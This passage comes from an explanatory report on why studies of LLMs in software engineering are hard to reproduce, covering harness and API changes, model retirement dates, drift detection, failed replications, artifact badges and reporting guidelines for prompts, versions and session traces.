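| April 16 to 20 | A built-in instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

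Anthropic lowered the default effort because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. A message in the program announced the change, but most users kept the new default, and many felt that the agent had become less intelligent. The word limit in the system prompt had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests while removing the prompt's instructions line by line, and one test showed that the limit had reduced performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

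Researchers who called the same models directly would not have been affected, because all three changes were in the harness and Anthropic's API worked as before. The lost reasoning would also hardly affect an automated benchmark, which rarely leaves a session idle for an hour. It could affect most afternoons in a study of professional programmers, because they may leave sessions idle over lunch.

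Setting the effort explicitly would have avoided the March 4 change. Staying on one version of Claude Code, with automatic updates off, would probably have avoided the other two, since Anthropic fixed both in numbered releases. If a paper gives only the model's name, a second team can't know which of these configurations the study used.

API defaults and versions can also affect whether a study is reproducible. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have access to their reasoning from all earlier turns, while earlier models have access only to reasoning from the current turn. Updating only the model name in an agent study would therefore also change how much of its earlier planning the model can use. Anthropic's API has dated versions, and the October 21, 2026 version rejects temperature, top-p and top-k for every model, including older models that still accept a temperature under an earlier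 version. Studies should therefore record the API version too.

### How long a hosted model lasts

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish retirement dates for their models. When a model's identifier contains a date, readers can estimate how long the model was available, although that date can be a few weeks earlier than the public release. The table uses Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent lists.

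| Snapshot | Shutdown | Months from the date in the name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | February 19, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | June 15, 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | August 5, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | November 30, 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | January 22, 2027 | 15 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | October 23, 2026 | 29 |
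| o3 (April 2025) | December 11, 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | December 11, 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | January 14, 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | April 1, 2027 | 17 |

The 11 dated Claude models that Anthropic retired from July 2025 to November 2026 lasted 12 to 25 months, with a median of 14. The five that date from 2025 lasted 12 to 14 months. OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns in November 2026 had 13 dated text models, with lifetimes of 12 to 30 months and a median of 18.

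Suppose a team starts its experiments three months after a model's release, spends four months on the experiments and writing, and waits eight months from submission to publication. The paper would appear 15 months after the release. At the median lifetimes, a Claude model would already be gone and an OpenAI model would have three months left. If reviewers ask for an extra experiment late in the process, the team may no longer be able to run it.

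Publishing a preprint greatly shortens the time between running a study and releasing its results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka finished their runs on September 17, 2026 and released their paper that month. Choosing a newly released model also gives others more time to reproduce the study before the model is retired. Anthropic lists the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, which is November 9, 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2.

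Providers give short notice before shutting down a model, compared with the length of a research project. Anthropic gives at least 60 days, and its recent notices have been within two days of that minimum. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants such as those for coding, and as little as two weeks for previews. However, it announced the shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on October 14, 2026, three months in advance.

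When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions that customers have trained further on their own data. OpenAI also scheduled its stored prompts and evaluation platform to shut down on November 30, 2026, so a team that had kept its prompts there needed its own copy.

Researchers can sometimes keep access to a model for longer. Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform set their own retirement dates for Claude models, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative studies among the drawbacks of retirement. It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make old models available again, but gives no date.

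### Detecting a change during a study

Researchers can't prevent most of these changes, but they can find out about some and limit the damage from others.

| Method | What it catches or prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Request a snapshot | Moves of an alias | Changes to servers |
| Log the returned model name | Moves of an alias, and requests sent to another model | Changes under the same name |
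| Log the system fingerprint | Some changes to the server configuration | Whether the change affects the answers |
| Send control prompts throughout the study | Changes in the answers, whatever the cause | Faults that affect few requests |
| Interleave the conditions | A change that would look like a difference between them | A shift in every condition's score |

Some of OpenAI's responses include a system fingerprint, a short code that represents the configuration of the servers that produced the answer. If the code changes during a study, the researcher knows to compare the results from before and after the change. An unchanged code is weaker evidence that the system stayed the same, because the provider decides which changes alter the code, and a load balancer sending requests to the wrong machines might not alter it. Many models and interfaces return no fingerprint, which is also worth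 recording.

Control prompts are a fixed set of short requests that the researcher repeats, for example, every day of the study. Single answers vary anyway, so the comparison has to be between many answers from one day and many from another. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use a measure called energy distance for this:

D = 2 · d(X, Y) − d(X, X′) − d(Y, Y′)

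Here d(X, Y) is the average difference between an answer from the first day and one from the second, and the other two terms are the average differences between two answers from the same day. If nothing has changed, D is about zero. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time on Monday and 60% on Friday, and the difference between two answers is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Then d(X, Y) is 0.44, the same-day averages are 0.32 and 0.48, and D is 2 × 0.44 − 0.32 − 0.48 = 0.08.

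To judge whether 0.08 could be chance, the researcher runs a permutation test, shuffling the answers between the two days many times and counting how often the shuffled D is at least as large. Leshin and colleagues add up the distances over all the prompts and accumulate the evidence over time. In controlled trials, their monitor detected changes in model version, server software and quantisation (storing the parameters with fewer digits to save memory).

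Detecting the drop from 80% to 60% four times out of five with a single prompt would take about 80 requests on each day. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces a method that first searches for "border inputs", prompts on which a model's leading tokens are nearly tied. These near-ties make answers hard to repeat, but they are useful here because a tiny change in the model shifts them a long way. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and its developers tried it on 131 hosted endpoints (the addresses to which users send requests).

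Some providers also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. These can reveal a change even when the chosen token stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers requested a single token from each of 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about one endpoint in seven. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

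No affordable set of control prompts would have caught the early stage of Anthropic's routing fault, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, because 100 control requests would include fewer than one misrouted request on average. Control prompts also can't show how much a change affected the study. To check that, the researcher can rerun a few of the study's tasks and compare the new results with the earlier ones.

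Interleaving the trials of two tools protects the comparison between them even when nobody notices that the model has changed. If a provider's update halfway through a study lowers every later score by 3 points, a team that ran all of tool A's trials first would find tool B 3 points worse than it is. If the team had alternated the tools, both average scores would fall by 1.5 points and the gap between them would be correct.

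None of these methods can bring back an earlier version of a hosted model. If control prompts reveal a change in week six of a study, the researcher can report it, split the results by date, or run everything again on the new version.

### Keeping a copy of an open-weight model

Unlike a hosted model, an open-weight model remains available unchanged if the team archives it. Recording only its name on a download site isn't enough, because the files under that name can change and other people often upload converted versions. The team should keep the model's files, including the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the template that formats the prompt. A second team can confirm that it has exactly the same files by using a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, because changing even one digit in a file changes the code.

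The record also needs to include the quantisation. Two teams can report using the same model when one ran the original 16-bit parameters and the other ran a 4-bit version, which rounds every parameter much more coarsely. A checksum of the files each team ran identifies the version. The checksum doesn't cover the hardware or server software, which can still change the generated text.

Researchers lose most of this benefit when they use an open-weight model through a hosting company. Leshin and colleagues monitored one model at several hosts and found that its stability differed substantially between hosts and over time at a single host. Of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study, 34 were to open-weight models, so open weights alone don't keep a hosted service stable. This count isn't evidence that hosts change open models more often than closed ones, because few closed models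 return log-probabilities.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka pinned the versions of their agents and the names of their open-weight models, but acknowledged having no record of which builds the hosts chose to run. A second team could download the same models but couldn't confirm that they match what the hosts served. A team that has to use a host can at least name it, send every request to that host if an intermediary would otherwise spread them over several, and run the control prompts on both the host and its own copy of the weights. If the answers differ, the team knows before publication that the downloadable model isn't quite the one it tested.

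## What happened when researchers repeated published studies

Angermeir and colleagues ran into most of the problems described so far when they tried to repeat studies from 2024. They wanted to know how many studies another team could run using only the published materials, and whether the results would match those originally reported.

### From 85 papers to five

Researchers searched the papers of the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) by keyword, read the 109 matches, and kept the 78 that ran experiments with LLMs. Few of these had usable artifacts, so they added seven papers with ACM artifact badges from the 2024 Automated Software Engineering conference (ASE). Of the 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those had artifacts that looked complete. Thirteen of the 18 were missing something essential or would not run, which left five studies.

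The team ran each study up to 30 times or until it had spent $500. Four of the five cost $40 or less for all 30 runs, so money was rarely the obstacle. The researchers did not contact the original authors, because their help could bias an independent repeat. The results therefore show whether an outsider can reproduce a study using only its published package, which is a harder test than having the original team repeat its own work.

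The researchers compared the old and new numbers using a Bayesian bootstrap, which gives every run a random weight instead of resampling. They computed percentiles of the weighted results, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged each percentile. The range between the averaged 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles should contain about 95% of single runs. If the published number fell inside this range, they counted it as likely to be reproducible.

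### Five studies, run again

No study reproduced fully, two did so in part, and three did not. The table gives one example from each.

| What the study tested | Example | Published | Range in the repeat | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | Successful translations from Python | 79.9% | 45.6 to 55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | Score of the new method on PHP | 19.99 | 16.62 to 17.01 | Not reproduced |
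| Writing regular expressions | First answers equivalent to the correct one | 11.8% | 7.5 to 9.2% | Not reproduced |
| Detecting vulnerabilities | Precision with one prompt | 75.2% | 53.1 to 81.5% | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing logs | Similarity score on Hadoop logs | 0.953 | 0.952 to 0.953 | Partly reproduced |

Angermeir and colleagues repeated only the translations from Python and Go on one dataset from the translation study by Pan and colleagues, because each run cost about $30 and their budget covered 15 runs. The original paper reported success rates of 79.9% from Python and 85.5% from Go. The best of the 15 runs reached 56% and 55%.

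The code summarisation study, by Ahmed, Pai and colleagues, tested whether adding facts about a program to the prompt helps a model describe it. Much of the work used a model that OpenAI had since retired, so the team could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5. None of the published numbers fell inside the new ranges. Adding facts still slightly beat the ordinary prompt on Java, but now did worse on Python and PHP.

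A regular expression is a pattern for matching text, and a badly written one can take so long on certain inputs that it stalls a program. Siddiq, Zhang and colleagues measured whether models write correct and safe ones. When researchers repeated the study, only five of the 26 original numbers fell inside the ranges. Some trends held, such as scores rising when the model had more attempts.

Two thirds of the numbers from the vulnerability study by Zhou, Zhang and Lo were inside the ranges. The team also checked 32 numbers from a log parser by Xiao, Le and Zhang, and 25 of them were inside the ranges. A log parser sorts the messages a program records into templates.

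Counting how many published numbers fall inside the range of repeated runs is a poor measure of how well a study held up, because noisy measures pass too easily and steady ones fail over small differences. The vulnerability detector's precision ran from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so almost any published figure would have passed. The log parser's similarity score on Mac logs ranged only from 0.896 to 0.902, so the published 0.881 failed, though hardly any user would notice the difference. Some misses are also normal, since a new run falls outside the range of 30 earlier runs about 6% of the time (2 in 31). Even a perfect repeat of the log parser would have missed about two of the 32 numbers. Software engineering has no settled alternative, and *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (2026) found little explicit discussion in the field of how close a repeat must come to count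 as confirmation.

### What the translation gap can and cannot show

Chance does not explain the translation result. The 15 runs from Python spanned about 10 points, and the published score lay almost 25 points above the top of their range. Three explanations remain, and the experiment can't tell them apart:

- **A different model.** Pan and colleagues did not say which version of GPT-4 they used, so the second team had to guess and chose `gpt-4-0613`.
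- **A fault in the rebuilt setup.** The artifact had no ready-made environment for running programs in the five languages, so the second team built one.
- **A mistake in the original study,** or a step that the paper left out.

The repeat used `gpt-4-0613`, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that this version put formatting marks around its code and so failed a judge that expected bare programs. If the original study used the March version, the same scoring script could have rejected many correct translations in the repeat. This is speculation, but with saved responses from the original study, the second team could test most of it by scoring the original translations in its own environment. A result near 80% would rule out the environment as the cause and point to the model's new responses. A result near 50% would point to the environment or the original scoring.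 OpenAI has since retired `gpt-4-0613`, so nobody can rerun the second team's half of the comparison either.

The same uncertainty affects the other failures. For the regular expressions, the original paper named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but its code did not. The second team used a later version and had to reconstruct missing evaluation code. For the summaries, the team had to guess both the model version and how to turn the method on.

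The five cases also do not show whether fixing a model version helps. Angermeir and colleagues list the summarisation study in their overview as having set a dated version, but they write in their account of that study that it named none.

### Mostly ordinary obstacles

The problems that blocked the 18 promising studies would be familiar to anyone who has tried to run another team's code:

| Obstacle | Studies affected, of 18 |
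|---|---|
| Missing parts, such as a single script | 6 |
| Unstated or conflicting versions of supporting software | 6 |
| Faults in the code, such as file paths that exist only on the author's machine | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not run at all | 2 |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
| A retired outside service | 1 |

The three failed reproductions ran, but their results differed from the published ones, and nobody could interpret the difference without knowing which model had produced the originals. Angermeir and colleagues conclude that retired models are the only obstacle specific to commercial LLMs, which is true only of obstacles that stop a study from running. The other obstacles at that stage are ordinary faults.

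The 85 papers often left out those details. Eight named no specific model and wrote only "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Only 29 gave the temperature, 14 gave top-p or top-k, and 22 explained how they dealt with the limit on input length. More papers, 50, gave their prompts or prompt templates. Thirty-five papers shared no code or data, and 15 shared too little to reconstruct the study.

LLM studies share software engineering's poor record on reproducibility, but the evidence is too thin to show that they are worse than the rest of the field. For *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 650 hours on 100 ICSE artifacts from 2015 to 2024, covering all kinds of research. They got 40 to run fully, 13 of them without changes, and 14 of the 40 reproduced the original results. Among the LLM studies, 5 of 18 were runnable and none of those 5 reproduced.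 Both rates are lower, but the samples are tiny. With 18 artifacts, a true rate anywhere between about 13% and 51% would fit the data, and that range includes the broader sample's 40%. If 35% of runnable LLM studies reproduced, as in the broader sample, a group of five would still contain none about 12% of the time. The two teams also judged success differently.

Results in security research are similar. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, examined 104 papers in which LLMs or agents check software vulnerabilities and could access the artifacts of 59. Of the 18 artifacts Chen tried, 10 completed their own procedures as supplied and one more did so after a repair to its environment, though an artifact can complete its procedure without matching the published result.

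### Two repeats that came closer

Some repeats in 2026 came closer to the original results. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) reused the faulty programs, feedback messages and scoring scripts of FeedbackEval, a benchmark of 394 Python repair tasks. In each task, the model gets a broken program and one kind of feedback, such as the output of a failed test. GPT-4o repaired 55.6% on average, compared with 56.4% in the original study, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 60.2%, compared with 60.8%.

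The close match is partly luck. GPT-4o's overall figure is the plain average of two sets of tasks, and the repeat scored 3.4 points lower on HumanEval but 1.7 points higher on CoderEval, so the differences partly cancelled. The ranking of feedback types on HumanEval also changed. Test output was the most helpful in the original, at 85.6%, but in the repeat it scored 78.7%, just behind a simple request to fix the code. The repeat confirmed the broad findings that test output was the best feedback overall and that elaborate prompts gave little benefit.

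Conditions for repeating the study were good because the original paper was recent, its materials were mostly available, and each repair took one response instead of a long agent trial. The team also ran the dated Claude snapshot before Anthropic retired it. Even so, it had to drop the experiment on repeated repair attempts because the published materials did not include the list of 100 sampled tasks or their tests.

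Using an open-weight model doesn't guarantee that a repeated study will match the original results. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, 2026) repeated a study of a tool that looks up descriptions of known vulnerabilities and gives them to a model along with the code to check. The study's main score is the share of 586 pairs in which the model correctly classifies both the vulnerable function and its repaired version. Random guessing would score 0.25.

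With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the average of three runs was 0.26, the same as the published score. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the score was 0.22, below the published 0.30. The DeepSeek model ran out of memory on 21 pairs, even on eight large GPUs, and the tool left those pairs out of the score. Even if the model had got all 21 right, its score would have risen only to about 0.25. The original tool called its models through online services, so the DeepSeek model behind the published score may have differed from the downloadable one in its settings or software. The team also ran DeepSeek only once.

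The part of the study that was successfully reproduced shows that the model can rarely tell a vulnerable function from its repair. Its score of 0.26 on 586 pairs is indistinguishable from guessing on that measure, though it did somewhat better than chance on individual functions.

### Seven kinds of problem in 640 papers

Rerunning studies is slow, so other researchers inspect papers and their artifacts for signs of trouble. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* covers 640 papers from 2020 to 2025. Its team read each paper, opened any linked code and recorded seven kinds of problem, which they call "reproducibility smells":

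| Kind of problem | Typical example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Access and legal | No licence, or reliance on a restricted model or dataset | 35.9% |
| Code and execution | No code, a dead link, or a missing main script | 35.5% |
| Versioning | Software, data or model named without a version | 32.2% |
| Environment and tooling | No list of required software | 21.1% |
| Model | Missing weights, prompts or sampling settings | 9.2% |
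| Data | Unavailable data, or unexplained preparation steps | 8.0% |
| Documentation | Vague or scattered instructions | 3.6% |

Only 85 papers (13.3%) had none of these problems, and the true number is probably lower, because the team's more detailed counts don't match the table. Missing prompt templates are part of the team's definition of a model problem, yet the team found 199 papers without exact templates and recorded model problems in only 59. Similarly, 572 papers did not describe their hardware, but only 135 were recorded as having an environment problem. The percentages of papers with each problem are therefore better treated as minimums than as estimates.

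The problems also tend to occur together. Of the 230 papers with access or legal problems, 100 also had versioning problems, as one would expect of studies that depend on a commercial model without specifying its exact version.

The trend over time is unclear. The share of papers with code problems fell from 44.1% in 2023 to 22.8% in 2024, then rose to 31.4% in 2025. Over the same three years, the share with access and legal problems rose from 28.7% to 49.6%, then fell to 40.2%. Versioning problems rose from 12.5% in 2022 to about 40% in 2024 and 2025. The researchers attribute the increases to commercial models, but their sample changed at the same time. Papers up to January 2024 came from an earlier review that covered many journals, conferences and preprints, whereas nearly all later ones came from three top conferences. Better sharing can also expose more faults, since inspectors can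 find unpinned software versions only in published code.

Two of the authors, Siddiq and Santos, also wrote the regular expression study that failed to reproduce. Their experience suggests that even careful researchers can easily leave out details a second team needs.

### What an artifact badge is worth

ACM has three main kinds of badge. "Artifacts Available" means the authors have placed their materials in a permanent archive. "Artifacts Evaluated" means reviewers have examined the materials, and this badge has two levels, functional and reusable. "Results Validated" means a separate study has confirmed the findings. ACM leaves the review procedure largely to each conference.

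In Angermeir and colleagues' sample, about half of the artifacts with the "reusable" badge no longer met ACM's requirements a year later. Four were incomplete, three did not work, and one had inadequate instructions. Most of the artifacts they checked had not changed since the conferences, so either the reviewers had missed the faults or something the artifact depended on, such as a software library or a hosted model, had changed or disappeared. One artifact with only the "available" badge was no longer available because its repository had expired.

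Badges are not worthless, though. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* concludes that they don't guarantee reproducibility, and its counts for 2025 allow a more specific comparison:

| Problem, papers from 2025 | With a badge (34 papers) | Without a badge (135 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Access and legal | 18% | 46% |
| Code and execution | 21% | 34% |
| Environment and tooling | 12% | 24% |
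| Versioning | 50% | 39% |

Papers with badges had fewer problems in three of the four categories, perhaps because authors with tidy materials are more likely to apply for one. They did no better on versions, the one category reviewers can easily overlook, because code with unpinned software runs during the review and breaks later, when a library changes. A badge is therefore reasonable evidence that the materials exist and that someone looked at them, but weak evidence that the code will still run next year.

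The same paper proposes a Reproducibility Maturity Model to replace the yes-or-no badge. It rates a study on five things: access to the materials, description of the environment, exactness of versions, ease of running the whole experiment, and licences. The ratings lead to one of four levels:

- **Level 0:** materials are missing or unusable.
- **Level 1:** the experiment works at publication but needs manual effort and may soon break.
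- **Level 2:** everything is archived, licensed, pinned to exact versions and runnable from start to finish.
- **Level 3:** an independent team has rerun the experiment and obtained the key findings.

Separating "works today" from "built to last" is an improvement. But the study places the 13.3% of papers without recorded problems at level 2, described as containerized, although only 33 of the 640 papers supported Docker, the usual container software. The study also states that over 40% of "functional" artifacts from 2024 and 2025 fail within months, but it inspected artifacts and did not rerun them over time.

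The scale doesn't suit hosted models. Level 2 requires models to be in permanent storage, which only the provider of a hosted model can arrange, so even the most careful study of a commercial model would stay at level 1. The level 3 checklist includes whether another team can reproduce the results "exactly", which is seldom possible with sampled output. Both levels could work if the scale accepted archived model responses in place of the model and required new responses only to agree within a stated margin.

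### Does a year-old result keep its value?

Angermeir and colleagues worry that even a sound study becomes a snapshot of a technology, adding little to lasting knowledge, once its model is no longer available. In their repeats, the translation scores and some of the summarisation scores fell. They therefore reject the defence that new models only improve, which would make an old score a lower bound on what LLMs can do.

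That evidence is weaker than it looks because both repeats used models of the same generation as the originals, and the translation score may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the model. Over longer periods, models have often improved greatly. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) cites reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, though the two tests used different setups. Progress also varies by task. When Kaniewski and colleagues moved the vulnerability tool from its Qwen model to a newer one, its score rose only from 0.26 to 0.28. Readers therefore can't assume that newer models will score at least as high as older ones did, or that an old score is out of date.

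Iacono argues that a dated result remains evidence about the system that the researchers tested, but that its conclusion applies less widely over time. For example, "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024" stays true, while "Language models score 68%" was too broad from the start and grows less accurate with every release. On this view, rankings and statements about what models can't do go out of date quickly. Findings about the kinds of mistakes models make may last longer, and findings about how people work with models may last longer still.

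Publishing faster would not keep most studies from being overtaken by newer models. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated LLMs, many of them in medicine. Among those from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Most of the delay came before peer review. Of the journal articles that a newer model had overtaken by publication, 80.6% were already behind at submission. Gabashvili adds that a successor's release does not make the earlier finding invalid.

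Iacono's defence depends on knowing which system the researchers tested, and many studies don't identify it precisely. A score for `gpt-4-0613` still describes a particular model after OpenAI retires it, but readers can't tell which model a score for "ChatGPT" describes. Only seven of the 40 papers Iacono collected gave a precise model version, though the collection is not a representative sample. For the eight papers in the ICSE and ASE sample that named no model, the missing name is a bigger problem than the model's age.

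Ahmed, Pai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, but their main claim was that extra facts in the prompt help. When the study was repeated, this held for only one of three programming languages. A finding about a method has lasting value if it holds across several models, and a study of one model can't show that, however well it is documented.

Sarkar finished measuring in June 2026, and by mid-August ten of the fifteen models named in the study had disappeared. Sarkar also tested eleven current models with a simplified prompt. Eight failed under a tight output limit because their reasoning used up the space, but gave valid answers under a generous one. A team that replaced the missing models with current ones and kept a tight limit could easily report that the original finding had failed to reproduce.

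## What to record and publish

When a paper lists "GPT-4" without a version, as the code translation study did, other teams have to guess which model to run. Since 2023, software engineering researchers have been working out what a paper should record to prevent this.

### From three threats to eight guidelines

*Breaking the Silence* (Sallou, Durieux and Panichella, 2023) named three threats to studies that use LLMs: closed models, test data leaking into training data, and results that others can't reproduce. Its recommendations to researchers and model providers included archiving model versions, measuring the variation across several runs, and keeping detailed records of each run.

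Sebastian Baltes and Stefan Wagner organised a session on the problem at a 2024 meeting of software engineering researchers in Barcelona. Wagner and colleagues turned the discussion into six preliminary guidelines, recommending that researchers state what the model did, report its version and the date, report its settings, publish the prompts, include an open model, and have people check the output. They also argued that different types of study need different advice, a distinction Sallou and colleagues had not made.

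Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22, expanded these into eight guidelines, adding ones on session traces, on benchmarks and metrics, and on limitations. At least two authors worked on each guideline, others reviewed it, and every author had to read and endorse the whole text. Outside experts and reviewers for the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* then commented on it. The latest revision dates from June 2026.

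The group developed the guidelines through a process like the one behind CONSORT, the reporting standard for clinical trials, and they reflect expert agreement. But the group did not test whether studies that follow the guidelines are easier to repeat, and it chose its examples to illustrate its points.

### Requirements and recommendations

A study that claims to follow the guidelines has to meet every "must". Authors may depart from a "should" if they have a good reason, but they should explain any departure that could weaken the study. These are the points that bear most on repeating a study:

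| | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and version, date of the experiment, every setting the researchers chose that affects output | Default settings, checksums, system fingerprints, quantisation |
| Prompts and harness | All prompts, the design of the harness, a summary of the agent's tools | Full tool descriptions, source code |
| Session traces | Full logs, in studies of how people use models | Full logs, in other studies |
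| Repetition | No requirement | Repeated runs, a reason for their number, statistical tests when comparing models |
| Open-weight model | No requirement | A baseline alongside any commercial model |

Most of the requirements are about disclosure, while the recommendations are mostly about method. A study can therefore meet every requirement with a single run of a hosted model if its authors disclose this and discuss the consequences.

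An earlier version required statistical tests for any comparison of models, but the June revision only recommends them. The older rule seems better for benchmark studies, where a small lead may be due to chance.

### Why each item matters

Readers can use the model's name and version to identify the system that produced the result, and the date to check the result against the provider's changelog and reports of faults. This information does not let them run a retired model or find out which servers answered the requests.

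Reporting default settings is recommended rather than required. However, if a paper lists only the settings that differ from the defaults, a second team has to find out what the defaults were at the time. Copying the full configuration into the supplementary files takes minutes, so there is little reason to skip it.

A second team can run the model files that a checksum identifies, but it cannot have a provider restore the configuration behind an old system fingerprint. Baltes and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3.3 model that anyone with suitable hardware can start with one command, using its published tag and checking its checksum. The tag also shows that this copy stores its parameters in 8 bits. Authors should name the quantisation method as well as the number of bits, because different methods round differently.

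Authors have to publish the prompts themselves, since a description such as "we asked the model to classify each commit" could fit thousands of different prompts. They should also give the exact formatting, including how they marked off code. If a program assembles the prompts, the authors have to document the code or rules it uses. Reviewers needn't demand a reason for every word, as long as another team could use the same prompts in the same way.

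Besides the prompt, an agent's harness sends the model a list of tools, and the order and wording of that list affect which tool the model picks. Many projects also add context files, such as `AGENTS.md`, with instructions for agents. Some companies keep their harness's built-in prompt secret and change it between releases, so a study of a commercial agent may be able to record only the version and the date. Baltes and colleagues suggest open-source harnesses such as OpenCode, which show more of what the model receives.

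Repeated runs measure chance variation but not changes the provider makes later. Authors should justify the number of runs, for instance with a power calculation based on pilot runs.

Other teams can still run an open-weight baseline after the hosted model disappears. If a new prompting method helps both models, they can recheck that result on the open one, but they can't use it to check the hosted model's score. In their guidelines, Baltes and colleagues ask reviewers not to penalise a study because its open model performs worse. An earlier version of the guidelines required an open model in every benchmark study, whereas the June revision recommends one.

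### Stored outputs after a model is gone

Baltes and colleagues use "session trace" for the record of everything that passed between the model and its surroundings. It consists of an interaction log, which contains the prompts and responses, and a runtime trace. The runtime trace contains each tool call with its arguments, result and place in the sequence, and shows which context files the agent loaded.

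Saved outputs let other researchers repeat the grading and analysis after the model is gone. How much they can do depends on what the authors kept:

| What the authors saved | What others can still do |
|---|---|
| The result of every trial | Redo the statistics, or compare two agents task by task |
| Final answers or programs | Run a corrected grader on them |
| Full traces | Look for broken rules, misclassified infrastructure failures and the causes of errors |
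| Several runs of each task | Estimate the variation between runs |

Suppose an agent passes 310 of 500 tasks, and a year later somebody finds that the tests for 12 of the tasks are faulty. If the study published the agent's programs, anyone can run corrected tests on those 12 and publish the right score. If it published only the percentage, the score of 62.0% could be wrong by up to 2.4 points, and nobody can correct it once the model is unavailable.

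Once a model is retired, nobody can run it again, try a different prompt or give it new tasks, even if the original outputs were saved. A study that ran each task once will only ever have one sample per task, which is another reason to repeat runs while the model is available. Readers also can't be sure that an archive includes every run, although timestamps and the provider's request identifiers make gaps easier to spot.

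Traces can also support studies that their authors never planned. Baltes and colleagues cite Bouzenia and Pradel, who converted the records of three software engineering agents into one format and published 120 runs containing 2,822 exchanges with models. Anyone can now study how those agents worked without paying to run them. Reuse depends on a readable format, so authors who publish a tool's own log files have to describe the format and name the tool's version.

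### Privacy, cost and hidden reasoning

Traces from a company's programmers may contain names, passwords and proprietary code. Baltes and colleagues require authors to anonymise personal details, replace proprietary code with placeholders and mark the changes. This protects the participants but makes the traces much less useful for checking results, because a grader can't test a program whose code is missing. Authors can still publish the result of every trial and a few complete examples that the company has approved.

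Publishing an agent's successful traces can damage a benchmark, because they contain solutions to its tasks and future models may train on them. Benchmark creators sometimes add a canary string, a unique marker that lets researchers check later whether a model has seen the text, and authors could add one to their traces. Restricting access would protect the tasks better, but ICSE 2027's *Open science policies* favour archives without registration forms or request procedures, though they allow exceptions for legal, ethical and technical reasons.

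Cost limits both the original study and its repeats, and few papers report enough for a second team to budget. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) covers 177 papers on LLMs from ICSE 2023 to 2025. Williams (2026) presented the results in *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects in LLM-based SE Research*. Half of the papers described their hardware, 10% gave the cost in money and 7% gave the number of tokens. Token counts are the most useful of these because a second team can multiply them by current prices. Of 57 authors who answered a survey, 56% were uncertain whether they could sustain the cost of commercial models over the next year, and another 9% said they could not.

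Researchers often cannot record a reasoning model's full reasoning, because many providers return only a summary of it or none at all. Others can still check the scores, since grading doesn't require this text, but researchers who want to explain why an agent chose a bad fix will be missing part of the evidence. Baltes and colleagues require authors to state what they could not observe.

### Two model statements

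Baltes and colleagues give a sample statement for a GPT-4 model, with a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8, a seed, a date and a system fingerprint. Several of those fields don't exist for many current models. The studies and numbers in the two statements below are invented.

In the first study, researchers compare two versions of a coding agent's instructions on 500 bug-fixing tasks. The agent uses a hosted reasoning model.

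| Statement | Comment |
|---|---|
| We used `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` through OpenAI's API. Every response carried this name. | The name is a dated snapshot, and the log shows that no request went to another model. The servers remain unknown. |
| We ran the study from November 2 to 13, 2026, alternating the two versions. | Readers can look up changes on those dates. Alternating spreads an unnoticed change over both versions. |
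| We set reasoning effort to high. At this level, the API rejects temperature and top-p. | Without the second sentence, readers might assume a temperature of 0. |
| We capped each response at 32,000 tokens, including reasoning. | With a lower cap, a second team might see more unfinished answers. |
| The responses included no system fingerprint. | Otherwise readers can't tell whether the authors forgot it. |
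| The agent ran in version 1.4.2 of our harness. The package contains its code, prompts, tool descriptions and context file. | This fixes the part that the authors control. |
| We ran each version five times. The standard deviation between pilot runs was 1.0 point, so we can detect a difference of about 2 points. | The number of runs has a reason, and readers know that the study could miss a smaller difference. |
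| Of 5,000 trials, 41 ended in infrastructure failures. We reran them under rules that we had fixed in advance. | The treatment of these trials can move the average score by at most 0.8 points. |
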